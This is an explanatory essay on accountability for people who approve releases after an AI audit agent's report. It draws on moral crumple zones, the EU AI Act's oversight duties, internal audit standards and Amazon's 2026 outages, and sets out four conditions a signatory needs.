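Matthias worries that nobody can fairly take the blame, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will take it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

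Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room's instruments led the operators to think there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe that helped cause the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

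She finds the same pattern in aviation. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They misunderstood what was happening, and the aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

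In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's original automatic brakes did not work in self-driving mode. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the driver had been streaming a television show, as the police concluded, she was partly at fault, but she had not decided to disable the automatic brakes.

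A manager who approves an agent's clean report could easily end up in the same position. Elish describes a 2015 proposal by Tesla that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, which would leave them with all the responsibility even though the car did nearly all the work.

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. She complains that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's. Someone asked to accept a risk before release may have days to decide and the option of refusing, which can put them in a much better position than the Air France pilots.

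Her counterexample suggests another safeguard, which is to keep a record of exactly what an audit agent showed the person who signed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. It had indicated to the technicians that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the public heard about the accidents, nearly two years after the first, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software, so the manufacturer took the blame. A record of what the audit agent showed can make that kind of inquiry easier.

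### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to manage the risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement. It also requires tests against metrics and thresholds the provider has defined beforehand. An audit agent could compare the results with those thresholds, but the provider remains responsible for the thresholds themselves. Article 17 requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of its managers and other staff, and it would be natural to name the person who accepts the risk there.

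Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first could not comply by appointing a trainee who was forbidden to overrule the system.

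These articles don't require a person to approve every change to a program. Many audit agents will not count as high-risk systems, nor would the pump in the example if its software contained no AI. But a provider that used an agent to audit a high-risk system would still have to meet Article 9, whatever the agent concluded.

None of these duties is enforceable yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that both dates cover providers and deployers. The dates are fixed, even if the technical standards for complying with the act are late. In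 general, a system already on the market by the relevant date will fall under these rules only if its design later changes significantly.

The amendments also softened a broader duty. Instead of ensuring that staff understand AI, organisations now have to take measures to support that understanding. But deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

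### Auditors who report a risk but do not accept it

Internal auditors, who check an organisation's controls and report to its board, already separate reporting a risk from accepting it. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), if the head of internal audit concludes that managers have accepted more risk than the organisation's limits allow, she must discuss it with senior management. If they don't resolve the matter, she must take it to the board. She is not responsible for resolving the risk herself, because she would later have to audit her own decision.

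The standards also require auditors to obtain an explanation when managers miss the agreed date for fixing a problem. The head of audit then determines whether the delay or inaction amounts to accepting the risk.

An audit agent could follow the same rule. Suppose the pump company's board allows five late alarms in 1,000, and the safety director overrides a block on a version that had ten. The agent would report the override to the board, but her decision would stand unless the board reversed it. Reporting gives the agent less power than blocking does, because the work can continue while the board considers the report.

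An audit agent can track hundreds of deadlines without missing one, but a manager who dislikes its reports may be able to switch it off or narrow its instructions. The standards protect a human head of audit by giving the board a say in her appointment and removal. The board would need similar control over the agent's settings to keep it independent of managers.

### The disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

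In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several outages, one of which stopped customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, required junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off any AI-assisted change.

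In its public response, Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false and that the *Financial Times* corrected some of its initial claims. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also denies that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's claim that somebody deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a document before the meeting. The note may have contained a proposal that Amazon dropped, so it would be unwise to assume, without the note itself, that Amazon adopted the sign-off rule.

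A broader set of checks seems better established. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of internal documents that describe temporary restrictions on about 335 critical retail systems. Engineers working on these systems reportedly had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. The restrictions appear to have depended on the system's importance, not on whether anyone had used AI. That is more sensible than a rule for AI-assisted changes alone, because a human mistake in a payment system can do just as much damage, and engineers might hide their use of AI to avoid the extra signature.

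Amazon says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company attributes the outage to "engineering team user error", but admits that its systems let the error do more damage than it should have. Calling this a user error puts the engineer close to Elish's moral crumple zone. How fair that is depends on whether the engineer could have known the advice was out of date. A senior colleague's signature would have helped only if the colleague knew the system well enough to spot the mistake.

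### What a signatory needs

These arguments and accidents suggest four conditions for holding a signatory responsible. Matthias requires choice and knowledge, so the signatory needs the power to refuse and adequate information about both the product and the auditor. The Air France pilots show why she also needs time. In the Three Mile Island and Uber accidents, other people had determined what the operators could see and which safeguards were working, so she also needs control over the audit's scope and thresholds.

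The table compares two invented people, the pump company's safety director and a release manager at a payments company. Each signs a release after an audit agent has reported no open findings.

| Condition | Safety director | Release manager |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Power to refuse | She can stop the release, and her pay doesn't depend on its date | Only her boss can delay the release, and he has promised customers a date |
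| Adequate information | She has the alarm test results, the engineers' objections and the agent's results on planted faults | She has a green tick and a count of zero serious findings |
| Time | She has a week to consider one update | She has ten minutes to consider 70 changes |
| Control over scope and thresholds | She set them, and nobody can change them without her agreement | The company uses the vendor's default settings, which ignore missing tests |

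If a late alarm harms a patient, the safety director can fairly be asked to explain herself, because she knew alarms would sometimes be late and decided the benefit was worth the risk. She doesn't have to understand how the agent's model works, any more than the authorising official for a government computer system has to understand encryption. If the harm comes from a fault the agent missed, she answers for relying on an auditor she knew to be imperfect. She would have a good defence if the vendor had concealed a weakness it knew about.

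Suppose a fault at the payments company charges thousands of customers twice, and the agent missed it because nobody had tested what happens when a payment times out. The release manager had less than nine seconds to review each change and no authority to delay the release for a test, so her signature shows little more than that she was on duty. Her boss and whoever adopted the vendor's settings should answer for the release.

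A longer report would not solve the problem if the release manager still could not refuse to sign. The power to refuse matters most, because with it she can withhold her signature until she gets the time, evidence or tests she needs. If she has that power and signs without reading anything, she alone is to blame. The payments company could let her delay a release and protect her from her boss's displeasure when she does. If it will not do that, it should put her boss's name on the release instead.
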